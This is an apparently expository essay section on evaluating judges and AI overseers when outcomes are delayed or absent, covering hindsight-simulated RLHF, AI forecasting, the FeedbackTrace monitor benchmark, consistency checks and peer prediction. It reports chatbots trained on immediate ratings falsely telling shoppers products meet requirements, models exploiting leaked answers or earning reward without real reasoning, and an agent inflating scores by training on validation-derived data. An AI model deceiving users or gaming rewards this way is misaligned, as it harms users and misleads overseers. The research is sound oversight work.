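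Drawing attention to the decision-maker's reasoning may help when the grader already knows the outcome. In a 2016 study cited by Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by making people's intentions more prominent before others evaluated their decisions.

Fixed scoring rules limit the grader's discretion. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster who gives a 10% chance to something that happens, however sensible her reasons were. This is unfair in a single case, but over many cases good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The score is also the same whoever calculates it, provided the question was clear enough for everyone to agree on the answer. For decisions too rare to score this way, a hospital could write down in advance what a careful physician should check, then grade each file against that list. Cheney likewise concluded that practice guidelines were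 necessary because expert reviewers agreed so little about the standard of care. But if the list contains the wrong items, every grader will make the same mistake.

### The premortem

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, devised the premortem, a way to use hindsight before a decision. A team about to adopt a plan imagines that it is a year later and the plan has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down why it failed, without consulting the others. The members read out their reasons in turn, and the team revises the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Writing separately makes it harder for a confident leader to suppress doubts, and nobody seems disloyal for mentioning a problem because everyone has to explain the failure.

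Fischhoff's results suggest why this might work. In his third experiment, students who had read an outcome gave more reasons for their estimates than students who hadn't. He suggested that knowing the outcome makes it easier to tell where to look for reasons. A team that treats failure as a fact may therefore think of problems it would miss if it only asked whether the plan could fail. But a longer list of reasons doesn't show that the final decision is better.

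A premortem may also make failure seem too likely, just as reading about a Gurka victory made that outcome seem more likely. After the calibration course that Kelly and Mandel tested, analysts were less confident even where they had already been underconfident. A team can reduce this risk by recording its probability of success before and after the exercise. If it does this for many plans, it can later check which set of probabilities was more accurate.

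## Can later outcomes train and check the overseers of AI?

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated outcomes to train AI systems, much as a premortem uses an imagined outcome to improve a decision before anyone makes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person rates a chatbot's advice as soon as the conversation ends, before anyone has acted on it. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the paper's method, the rater first sees what would probably happen to someone who followed the advice.

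### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the idea that advice is only as good as its consequences. They define the user's utility, U, as the total reward over the N steps after a conversation ends at step k:

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ), for t = k to k + N

Here s is the state of the world, a is what the user does, r is how much the user values the result, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Nobody can observe U when the conversation ends, so an early rating has to rely on an estimate. There are two ways to make one:

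Foresight value = average U, with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average U, with s drawn from a world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

Here w is the information available to a world model, an AI model that predicts what happens next, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. In both formulas the user acts on z, so misleading advice can lead to a bad decision. But in the foresight value, z also affects how well the user expects that decision to turn out, so a chatbot can raise the value just by making the user too optimistic.

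In the main test, a shopper uses a chatbot to choose among three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of every product, but the shopper has to ask about them. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

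In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose the false claim makes a shopper 95% sure that she is buying a suitable television at the best price, and that such a purchase is worth 1 and any other purchase is worth −1. The foresight value of the false claim is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the false claim gets the better rating. If the world model includes the fact that no television has 8K resolution, the hindsight value of the false claim is −1, and the honest answer gets the better rating.

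The training works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each decision, such as a television that turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The simulated customer sees the outcomes and chooses the shop that gave the better service.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to give more answers like the preferred ones.

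Ordinary RLHF leaves out the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots and used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the customer and the world model. When one chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was 0.41, but its customers' average utility was 0.18.

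### The user study

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a chatbot with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

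| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the ordinary version were at first about as satisfied as those who used the hindsight-trained version, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Judged by first ratings alone, the two versions would have seemed equally good. First ratings correlated significantly with true utility only among people who used the hindsight-trained version, so training the chatbot differently also made users' immediate ratings more informative.

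Outcome bias was less of a problem here than in the medical cases because the chatbot had all the relevant facts. When a customer bought an unsuitable product on its advice, the advice was usually to blame. But if a chatbot sensibly recommended an operation with an 8% risk of death, a rater who saw the patient die might rate good advice poorly. Sampling many possible outcomes for the same advice would reduce this problem, provided the world model estimates the risk accurately.

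### Where simulated hindsight can fail

In the shopping tasks, a table listed every product's features, so checking a purchase took little more than looking it up. Most oversight tasks without a verifier have no such table. A world model that could reliably predict whether an AI system would cause harm would be extremely useful, but that prediction is what the overseer finds difficult.

The raters used in training were also simulated. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could be as low as about 70%, and people may agree more about televisions than about medical or legal advice.

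Liang and colleagues argue that the world model needn't be very accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, and so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting the predictions. They tested this by using the chatbot's own small model as the world model, and the average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But training can reward the chatbot for exploiting a mistake in the world model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a risky investment always pays off, a chatbot that persuades customers to buy it will get good hindsight ratings, even though the chatbot doesn't influence the prediction.

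The main version of the method also gives customers only partial hindsight, so they learn about the product they bought but not the others. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model and said it was the only suitable option, although there was another for $770. The customer would be satisfied with the racks and never learn about the cheaper machine. The funder who saw results only for the projects she funded had the same problem. Liang and colleagues also tested oracle hindsight, in which the customer learns about every product, but real customers rarely get that much information.

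A simulation also has to stop after some number of steps, N. Liang and colleagues show that the rewards after step N can change the comparison between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst reward at any step. This bound is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between the policies. A ten-step simulation can miss up to 31% of that largest difference if γ is 0.9, and up to 90% if γ is 0.99. Simulated hindsight is therefore least reliable for advice whose consequences come late and still matter a lot.

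Finally, some mistakes have no visible consequence to simulate. Lang and Forré point out that a person may see everything an AI system did and still be unable to evaluate it if, for example, she can't tell whether a proof is correct. Showing her what happened next helps only if an error in the proof causes something to go wrong.

### Training on real outcomes

Real outcomes remove the need for a world model, but they take time to arrive. Developers already use them to train AI forecasters. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model forecasts an event four separate times, each time reasoning afresh and giving a final probability. After the event resolves, each forecast receives a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the forecasts that scored above the group's average.

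Suppose the four attempts give an event probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.20, with an average of −0.59. Training strengthens the reasoning behind the 90% and 70% forecasts, which scored above average, and weakens the reasoning behind the other two. This penalizes the 50% forecast even if 50% was the right probability, but as with the Brier score, luck largely averages out over many events. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, always saying 70% gives an average score of −0.61, while always saying 90% gives −0.76.

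*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other weaknesses of a reward based only on the outcome. The reward arrives late and varies a lot by chance. When an AI system has run several searches before answering, it gives little information about which steps were useful. In some set-ups, it may also teach a model to give the base rate for every question, or to produce reasoning that rationalises what happened.

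Even so, this kind of training can work. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched the web for its own evidence, and its reward depended on its Brier score. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too small to establish which model forecasts better, but the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

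Outcomes can also train a model for work closer to oversight. Mule and colleagues trained one to predict which of two research ideas would do better. When they first used reinforcement learning alone, the model found ways to earn the reward without reasoning properly, and its explanations were incomplete. They then trained it on examples of complete reasoning before returning to reinforcement learning. Having the right answer to every training question was therefore not enough to produce explanations an overseer could use.

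### Leaked answers

Developers who don't want to wait for new events can use a backtest, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. But the model may find the answer instead of predicting it. The outcome may appear in its training data, or a web search may return an article published after the event. The question can also reveal the answer if someone wrote it afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.20 on questions whose answers it doesn't know. If 20 of 100 test questions leak their answers and it gets those exactly right, its score improves to 0.16, and it will appear to beat a forecaster that saw no leaks and scored 0.18. A leak during training is worse, because the model learns from the reward to look for leaked answers, a skill that is useless when the future is unknown.

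Developers use several defences against leaked answers. *Do Your Own Research* limited searches to information published before each question's cutoff date. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes 52,183 training questions that AI models wrote from news articles, with filters that checked the dates and removed questions that gave away the answer. Date checks can miss leaks because a web page with an old date may contain a later correction.

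*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) is stricter and trains only on questions that were still open during training. Training ended on 25 August 2026, and its Polymarket test questions came from markets that opened on or after 31 August. No search could have found the answers, but they also weren't available as rewards. As the title indicates, the method relies instead on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for good work. Someone then has to show that these criteria lead to accurate forecasts. The survey also describes FutureWorld, which keeps the outcome as the reward by forecasting open questions and waiting for them to resolve.

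### AI forecasters and people in late 2026

Forecasting tournaments show how much AI systems can achieve in a domain with plentiful outcomes. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still better than AI models, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

How close AI systems came to human forecasters depended on the comparison. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one bot finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half of that group. Teams of professionals had beaten teams of bots in every comparison up to then.

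In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that "parity" means the two were statistically indistinguishable. That doesn't show they are equal, because a test with too few questions could miss a real difference.

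On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. The result replaces the professionals' record as evidence of what the best systems can do, but it doesn't prove that they are better than the best people. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is usually lucky as well as skilled, and developers now enter many bots, with Metaculus counting 173 in a separate tournament in early 2026.

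Betting profits are even more selective evidence. Hindustan Times mentions a Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it would attract attention whether it came mostly from skill or luck.

By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind. Conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred, remained harder. Forecasting Research Institute experts thought AI was improving at them but still worse than the top superforecasters. This matters for oversight because a reviewer deciding whether to approve a system needs to know what would happen if it were released and if it weren't.

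A good record on questions that resolve within months also can't prove that a forecaster's long-range estimates are accurate, though it is some reason to take them seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the estimate for years.

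### Users' later objections

Most AI work lacks the agreed rules that settle forecasting questions, but the people who use it often complain when something is wrong. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns these complaints into FeedbackTrace, a test for AI monitors, which are models that check the work of other AI systems.

They began with records of real people using AI agents to write software. They looked for moments when a user corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or changed a requirement in response to what it had done. They then traced each objection back to an earlier decision by the agent. In one illustration, an agent's clean-up step would delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor receives the record only up to just before the objection, and has to identify the decision that the agent should have checked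 with the user and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

The final test has 100 sessions, each with one such decision. AI models drafted the answers and people corrected them, and two human reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100. Sun and colleagues tested eight monitors on both the ordinary record and a version that a program had reorganised into requests, actions and replies. Two AI judges scored each monitor's description of the decision from 0 to 1, with half credit for a partial match. The evidence score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

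| Monitor | Decision score, ordinary then reorganised | Correct evidence, ordinary then reorganised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.46, then 0.49 | 53%, then 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.51, then 0.51 | 54%, then 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48, then 0.49 | 55%, then 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38, then 0.48 | 48%, then 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.42, then 0.48 | 54%, then 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26, then 0.28 | 34%, then 37% |
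| Kimi K3 | 0.42, then 0.51 | 55%, then 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.44, then 0.52 | 51%, then 57% |

Reorganising the record usually helped, but even the best monitors got only about half the available credit for identifying the decision. For three of the monitors, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records to 42% in the longest third. Most of the monitors ran with reasoning switched off and the others with it set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

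In that test, the monitors knew that every session contained a decision to find. Sun and colleagues also tested three of the monitors on 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that did not.

| Monitor | Alarms when a decision needed checking, ordinary then reorganised | False alarms, ordinary then reorganised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90%, then 94% | 88%, then 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50%, then 58% | 40%, then 30% |
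| GLM-5.3 | 46%, then 54% | 36%, then 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all the decisions that needed checking because it raised an alarm about nearly everything. GLM-5.3 with the reorganised record discriminated best, but its false alarms could still waste a lot of time. If 50 of every 1,000 real sessions contained a decision that needed checking, it would catch 27 of them and raise 152 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be justified.

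User objections are an imperfect criterion. A user may object because she has changed her mind, and she can't object to a decision she never notices. A monitor could therefore do well on FeedbackTrace by learning what annoys users while missing subtler mistakes. The reviewers also knew what the user had objected to when they judged the agent's earlier decision, so hindsight bias may have made some decisions look more questionable than they were. But the method's big practical advantage is that it gets a delayed outcome from records companies already keep.

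### Which mistakes come to light

Later outcomes are most likely to expose an overseer's mistake when the mistake causes a visible problem for someone who can trace it back to the overseer's decision.

| Overseer's mistake | What may expose it | Why it may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving code that fails | A user runs into the failure | Few people use that part of the program |
| Approving the deletion of useful data | Someone needs the data | Nobody remembers that the data existed |
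| Approving an inflated research result | Someone repeats the experiment | The result looks like a success |
| Approving advice with slow effects | Many users do worse over several years | Other causes could explain the harm |
| Rejecting good work | Someone else tries it | Nobody uses it |

Mistakes that make work look better are especially hard to discover. In one of Sun and colleagues' case studies, an AI agent had expanded a model's training data with examples derived from validation data, which should be kept for testing. The model's score went up. A reviewer has less reason to investigate an apparent improvement than an unexpected fall in the score.

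Wrongly rejecting good work usually has no visible consequence either. An employer who judges reviewers only by the harm that follows their approvals therefore gives them a reason to reject too much. Suppose a reviewer receives 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones. If she approves 880 good outputs and 10 bad ones, those 10 can cause visible harm. If she approves only 300 good outputs and 2 bad ones, only 2 can, so her record looks better even though she has rejected 600 good outputs rather than 20. As with the funder's rejected applicants, the employer would discover these mistakes only by trying out some of the rejected work.

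### What a delay costs

A developer may replace a model before the outcomes of its decisions are known. Suppose a model makes mistakes at a steady rate, and half of the mistakes its overseer misses come to light within six months of being made, half of the rest in the next six months, and so on. If the developer replaces the model after four months, only about 20% of the missed mistakes will have come to light by then. If half of the remaining mistakes came to light every two weeks instead, more than 80% would have done so.

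Late results may still show that the reviewer trusts test results too much, which would matter with any model. But they are weaker evidence of how well she judges the new model, which may make different mistakes. Wen and colleagues showed that further training can make even the same model's mistakes harder to catch.

AI overseers are easier than people to test on past cases. A company can give a new monitor thousands of old cases with the outcomes removed and score its answers the same day, as Sun and colleagues did on a smaller scale. Forecasting startups do much the same, according to Hindustan Times, when they "wipe" a bot's memory and rerun it on past events to test new instructions. A person can't judge thousands of cases in a day, and she will remember them if she has to repeat the test. However, the answers may still have leaked to the monitor, and old cases test it on the mistakes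 of older models.

Learning from outcomes is reasonable when people can undo the mistakes but very harmful when they can't, because an overseer who doesn't know about a mistake will probably repeat it. If she approves 100 outputs a day and 1% of them contain a flaw that takes 90 days to surface, she will have approved about 90 flawed outputs before she learns of the first. If the flaw is a wrong figure in a report, the company can correct all 90. If it exposes customers' medical records, fixing the software won't make the records private again.

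A company can limit the harm by releasing a system to a few users first. Suppose people would use it a million times a day after a full release, and the company starts with 1% of that. A failure that occurs once in every 10,000 uses would then appear about once a day instead of 100 times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses would appear about once every ten days after a full release but only about once in 1,000 days during the trial, by which time the company would probably have replaced the system.

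## What can be tested when no outcome ever arrives?

Some judgments can never be tested against an outcome. Nobody learns what a rejected AI system would have done or what the correct sentence for a burglar was. An evaluator can still compare a judge's answers with that judge's earlier answers, the rules of probability, other people's answers, or any part of the question that can be checked. Each comparison identifies some bad judges, but an unskilled judge can still pass it.

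### Consistency on repeated cases

If a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of heart failure and later gives an identical patient 55%, at least one estimate must be off by 12.5 percentage points or more. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners judged 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case differed by more than 20 points 13% of the time.

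A judge can be perfectly consistent by giving every case the same score, so a useful test must also reward her for telling cases apart. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which Weiss and colleagues tested, divides discrimination by inconsistency. Discrimination here means only that different cases get different scores, not that the better cases get the higher ones. If a judge scores each of k cases n times, the two parts are:

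Discrimination = n × Σ (case average − overall average)² / (k − 1)

Inconsistency = Σ (score − case average)² / (k × (n − 1))

Someone who scores many cases at random will get a ratio of about 1. Suppose two reviewers each score four research reports twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. One scores only by length, which is unrelated to quality in these reports. The other considers the features that matter for quality but scores less consistently.

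| Report | Pages | True quality | Scores from the reviewer who goes by length | Scores from the other reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 5 |
| B | 40 | 6 | 8, 9 | 5, 7 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 4, 5 | 7, 9 |
| D | 25 | 2 | 6, 7 | 1, 3 |

The two reviewers spread their scores equally widely, so discrimination is 13.3 for each. Inconsistency is 0.5 for the reviewer who goes by length and 2 for the other, so their CWS scores are 26.7 and 6.7. An employer who saw only the CWS scores would wrongly choose the reviewer who goes by length.

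Weiss and colleagues accept that a high ratio is necessary for skill but not sufficient. They compared rankings by the index with rankings by accuracy on two tasks with known answers. The rankings correlated at 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and at 0.68 for 12 golfers putting at a target. These results are encouraging, but the students and golfers knew what they were aiming at, whereas a reviewer of research plans could more easily spend years attending to the wrong thing.

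Consistency does help when the cues are good. Random weights predicted better than the judges in Dawes's comparisons, and Yu and Kuncel (2020) found the same for managers' job performance in three datasets covering 847 people, as long as the weights stayed the same from case to case.

The index is harder to use outside a laboratory. Robinson and colleagues point out that it has no theory of which real cases count as alike, and two patients with the same complaint may need different treatment. AI judges pose another problem, because a program can give exactly the same answer every time it sees the same case. Its inconsistency is then zero and its ratio infinite, even if it bases its answers only on page count. An evaluator would have to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, and see whether the answer changes.

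### Contradictory probabilities

Suppose a reviewer gives a 30% chance that an AI system will cause an incident in its first year and a 20% chance that it will cause one in its first two years. At least one of these estimates is wrong, because any incident in the first year is also an incident in the first two years.

If she bets on these numbers, she is certain to lose money. She should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is an incident in the first year, and to sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if there is one within two years. These trades leave her $10 down. She loses only that $10 if an incident happens in the first year, because the two tickets cancel out, or if none happens in either year. If the first incident happens in the second year, she loses $110. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) makes the general point that breaking the axioms of probability exposes a person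 to a sure loss. Even without new information, she could have improved her forecasts by saying 25% both times, which would have made the sum of her squared errors smaller whatever happened.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) bases a test for AI models on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti on when a set of probabilities is free of contradictions. The test needs only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, so an evaluator can run it today on questions about 2050.

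Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in three fields:

- In chess, they showed the program Leela Chess Zero 200,000 positions without pawns, then rotated or mirrored the board, which can't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases.
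- In forecasting, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it wouldn't. The two numbers missed a total of 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs.
- In bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to some defendants but approved it when the researchers made their criminal records worse. This happened with 78 of 1,560 defendants.

If two of a judge's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one or prove that the judge lacks skill. The chess engine Leela plays far better than any person, even though some of its evaluations contradict each other.

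Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its answers to reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

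### Are coherent judges more accurate?

An astrologer would pass a coherence test if their forecasts obeyed the rules of probability, and someone who never thinks about the question might pass too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that a forecaster who always says 50% passes three of its ten checks.

Among the AI forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, however, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate. A forecaster's total inconsistency correlated with its Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For individual consistency checks, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.92. Part of the relationship exists because better models do better at most things. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a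 model's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction and found no reliable improvement in accuracy.

Later work supports this distinction. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web search. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and a full set of alternatives. The table shows changes from the uncorrected forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

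| Correction | Brier score | Failures of alternatives to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the probabilities to a nearby coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Training a model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some contradictions and was trained using the outcomes of earlier questions. Without the forecaster's reasoning, that method's improvement fell to 2.7%.

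Contradictions are more useful as a warning about particular answers. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a source is careful, and a 90% probability that a claim from that source is true if the source is careful and 50% if it is not. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%.

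The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from their own calculated answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. In every model, bigger contradictions tended to come with bigger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Potash notes that this is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. But answers that agree can still be wrong, and in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were on average about four times as far from the truth as from its calculated answers.

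### Agreement and peer prediction

An evaluator can also treat a group's average answer as correct. Weiss and colleagues tried this in their two experiments, and this method ranked people better than the CWS index did, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for putting. They recommend it for tasks that people do reasonably well.

Agreement on an answer is evidence for it only if the judges are right more often than wrong. Suppose 11 judges work independently and each is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Their majority will be right about 75% of the time. If misleading cases reduce each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. Yet any two judges agree 52% of the time in both situations, so an evaluator can't use their agreement to tell the situations apart. High agreement is common among real experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*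 cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The experts could agree because they are all close to the truth or because they learned the same mistakes.

Simply paying judges to agree also encourages them to give the answer they expect from others. Peer prediction is a way of paying for information instead. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models as follows:

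1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one of them, B, was to give the answer it gave.
3. The predictor reads another model's answer, A's, and estimates the same probability again.
4. A's score is the log of the second probability minus the log of the first.
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of models, and each predictor earns a score for the accuracy of its own probabilities.

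Suppose reviewers call half of all systems safe and half unsafe, and two honest reviewers agree 80% of the time. Before reading reviewer A's verdict, the predictor gives each possible verdict from reviewer B a 50% chance. After reading it, the predictor gives an 80% chance that B's verdict matches A's. A scores log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47 when B agrees and log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.92 when B disagrees. On average, A scores about 0.19 if it is honest, −0.22 if it always says "safe", and −0.64 if it always reports the opposite of its judgment.

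Honesty is A's best strategy here because A expects B to be honest and the predictor knows how their verdicts are related. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem requires all the models to share the same beliefs about those relations. Their second allows these beliefs to differ within a limit, provided that there are many models and predictors and their beliefs come from the same population. In both theorems, an honest answer is one that the model believes, which may still be false.

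The tests of peer prediction covered questions from 85 fields and used models of up to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model to earn high peer prediction scores restored most of the truthfulness it had lost in earlier training, even though the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. A model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. This suggests that a weak overseer may get more from comparing strong models' answers than from judging each answer directly.

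Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to forecasts that nobody can score for decades. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster thinks the other group will reason as well as she does, her own best estimate is also her best guess of their median. But if she thinks the chance of a disaster is 2% and expects the other group to say 10%, she will score better by saying 10%.

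### When all the judges share an error

Suppose the reviewers in the peer prediction example don't examine the systems and instead call a system safe if its documents are well formatted, which is true of half the systems. They always agree, so once the predictor has learned this, each reviewer scores log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69, more than three times the honest reviewer's 0.19. A newcomer who examines the systems carefully will score zero, because her verdicts are unrelated to theirs and so don't help predict them.

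This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare honest answers only with answers that distort what a model privately believes. The theorems don't cover models that ignore the question and all report some other feature they can see. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. If both groups read the same mistaken report and settle on 10% when the right answer is 2%, everyone gets a perfect score.

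Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed participant can help predict others' mistakes, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. The newcomer can't do this with a one-word verdict, but she could by writing that the system is unsafe despite its impressive documents, if the predictor can use the explanation. Adding reviewers with different training would also help, because they are less likely to rely on the same irrelevant feature.

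### Checking part of the answer

Many unanswerable questions contain parts that can be answered. Suppose an argument that an AI system is safe depends on five independent claims all being true. A reviewer thinks four of them are each 90% likely to be true and the fifth, about how the system will behave in situations nobody has seen, is 50% likely. The argument is then about 33% likely to hold. If colleagues investigate the first four claims and find one false, the argument fails. If they find all four true, its probability rises to 50%, and further work on those four can't raise it any more.

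The evaluator can also use the four results as a small test of the reviewer by comparing them with what she said beforehand. They don't test her on the fifth claim, or on whether she was right to divide the argument this way. Even when someone divides a question correctly, recombining the parts may not improve the answer. Where Potash found large contradictions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's calculated answers were closer to the truth than its direct ones 64% of the time, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had smaller errors on average when they answered directly.

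Simulated cases have known answers because someone designed them. Weiss and colleagues describe simulations of air traffic control in which trainees' CWS scores kept rising after their accident and intrusion counts had stopped improving. A simulation can therefore produce both outcomes and finer measures of performance. As with other tests that use known answers, skill shown in a simulation may not carry over to real cases, and designers can include only the dangers they have thought of.

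An early indicator is a result that arrives before the one people care about. Doctors may judge a drug by physiological measurements instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Weiss and colleagues point out that only a theory connects those measurements to survival. For AI systems, a company might count near misses, such as dangerous commands that a safeguard blocked. If there are 1,000 near misses for every serious accident, the company will collect evidence 1,000 times faster. But if it trains a system to avoid the actions its safeguard blocks, the system may cause fewer recorded near misses and just as many accidents, and the old ratio would then make it look safer than it is.

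People may also start to treat the part they can measure as the whole job. Suppose an employer grades reviewers on 20 facts that colleagues can look up in a safety report. One reviewer gets all 20 right but accepts a false assumption on which the conclusion depends. Another gets 18 right and rejects the assumption. The first gets the higher score, and both learn that time spent examining the assumption doesn't improve their scores. Robinson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in medicine, where symptom relief, quality of life and patient satisfaction can conflict, and patients differ in which matters most to them. A hospital that graded its doctors on satisfaction alone would measure something real but might encourage worse care.

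### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence of skill only if skilled judges pass it more often than unskilled ones. Suppose half of all judges are skilled, and 95% of skilled judges and 80% of unskilled ones pass a coherence test. A pass raises the chance that a judge is skilled from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

| Test | What a failure shows | When a pass is evidence of accuracy |
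|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | At least one of her scores is wrong | When she is known to use relevant cues |
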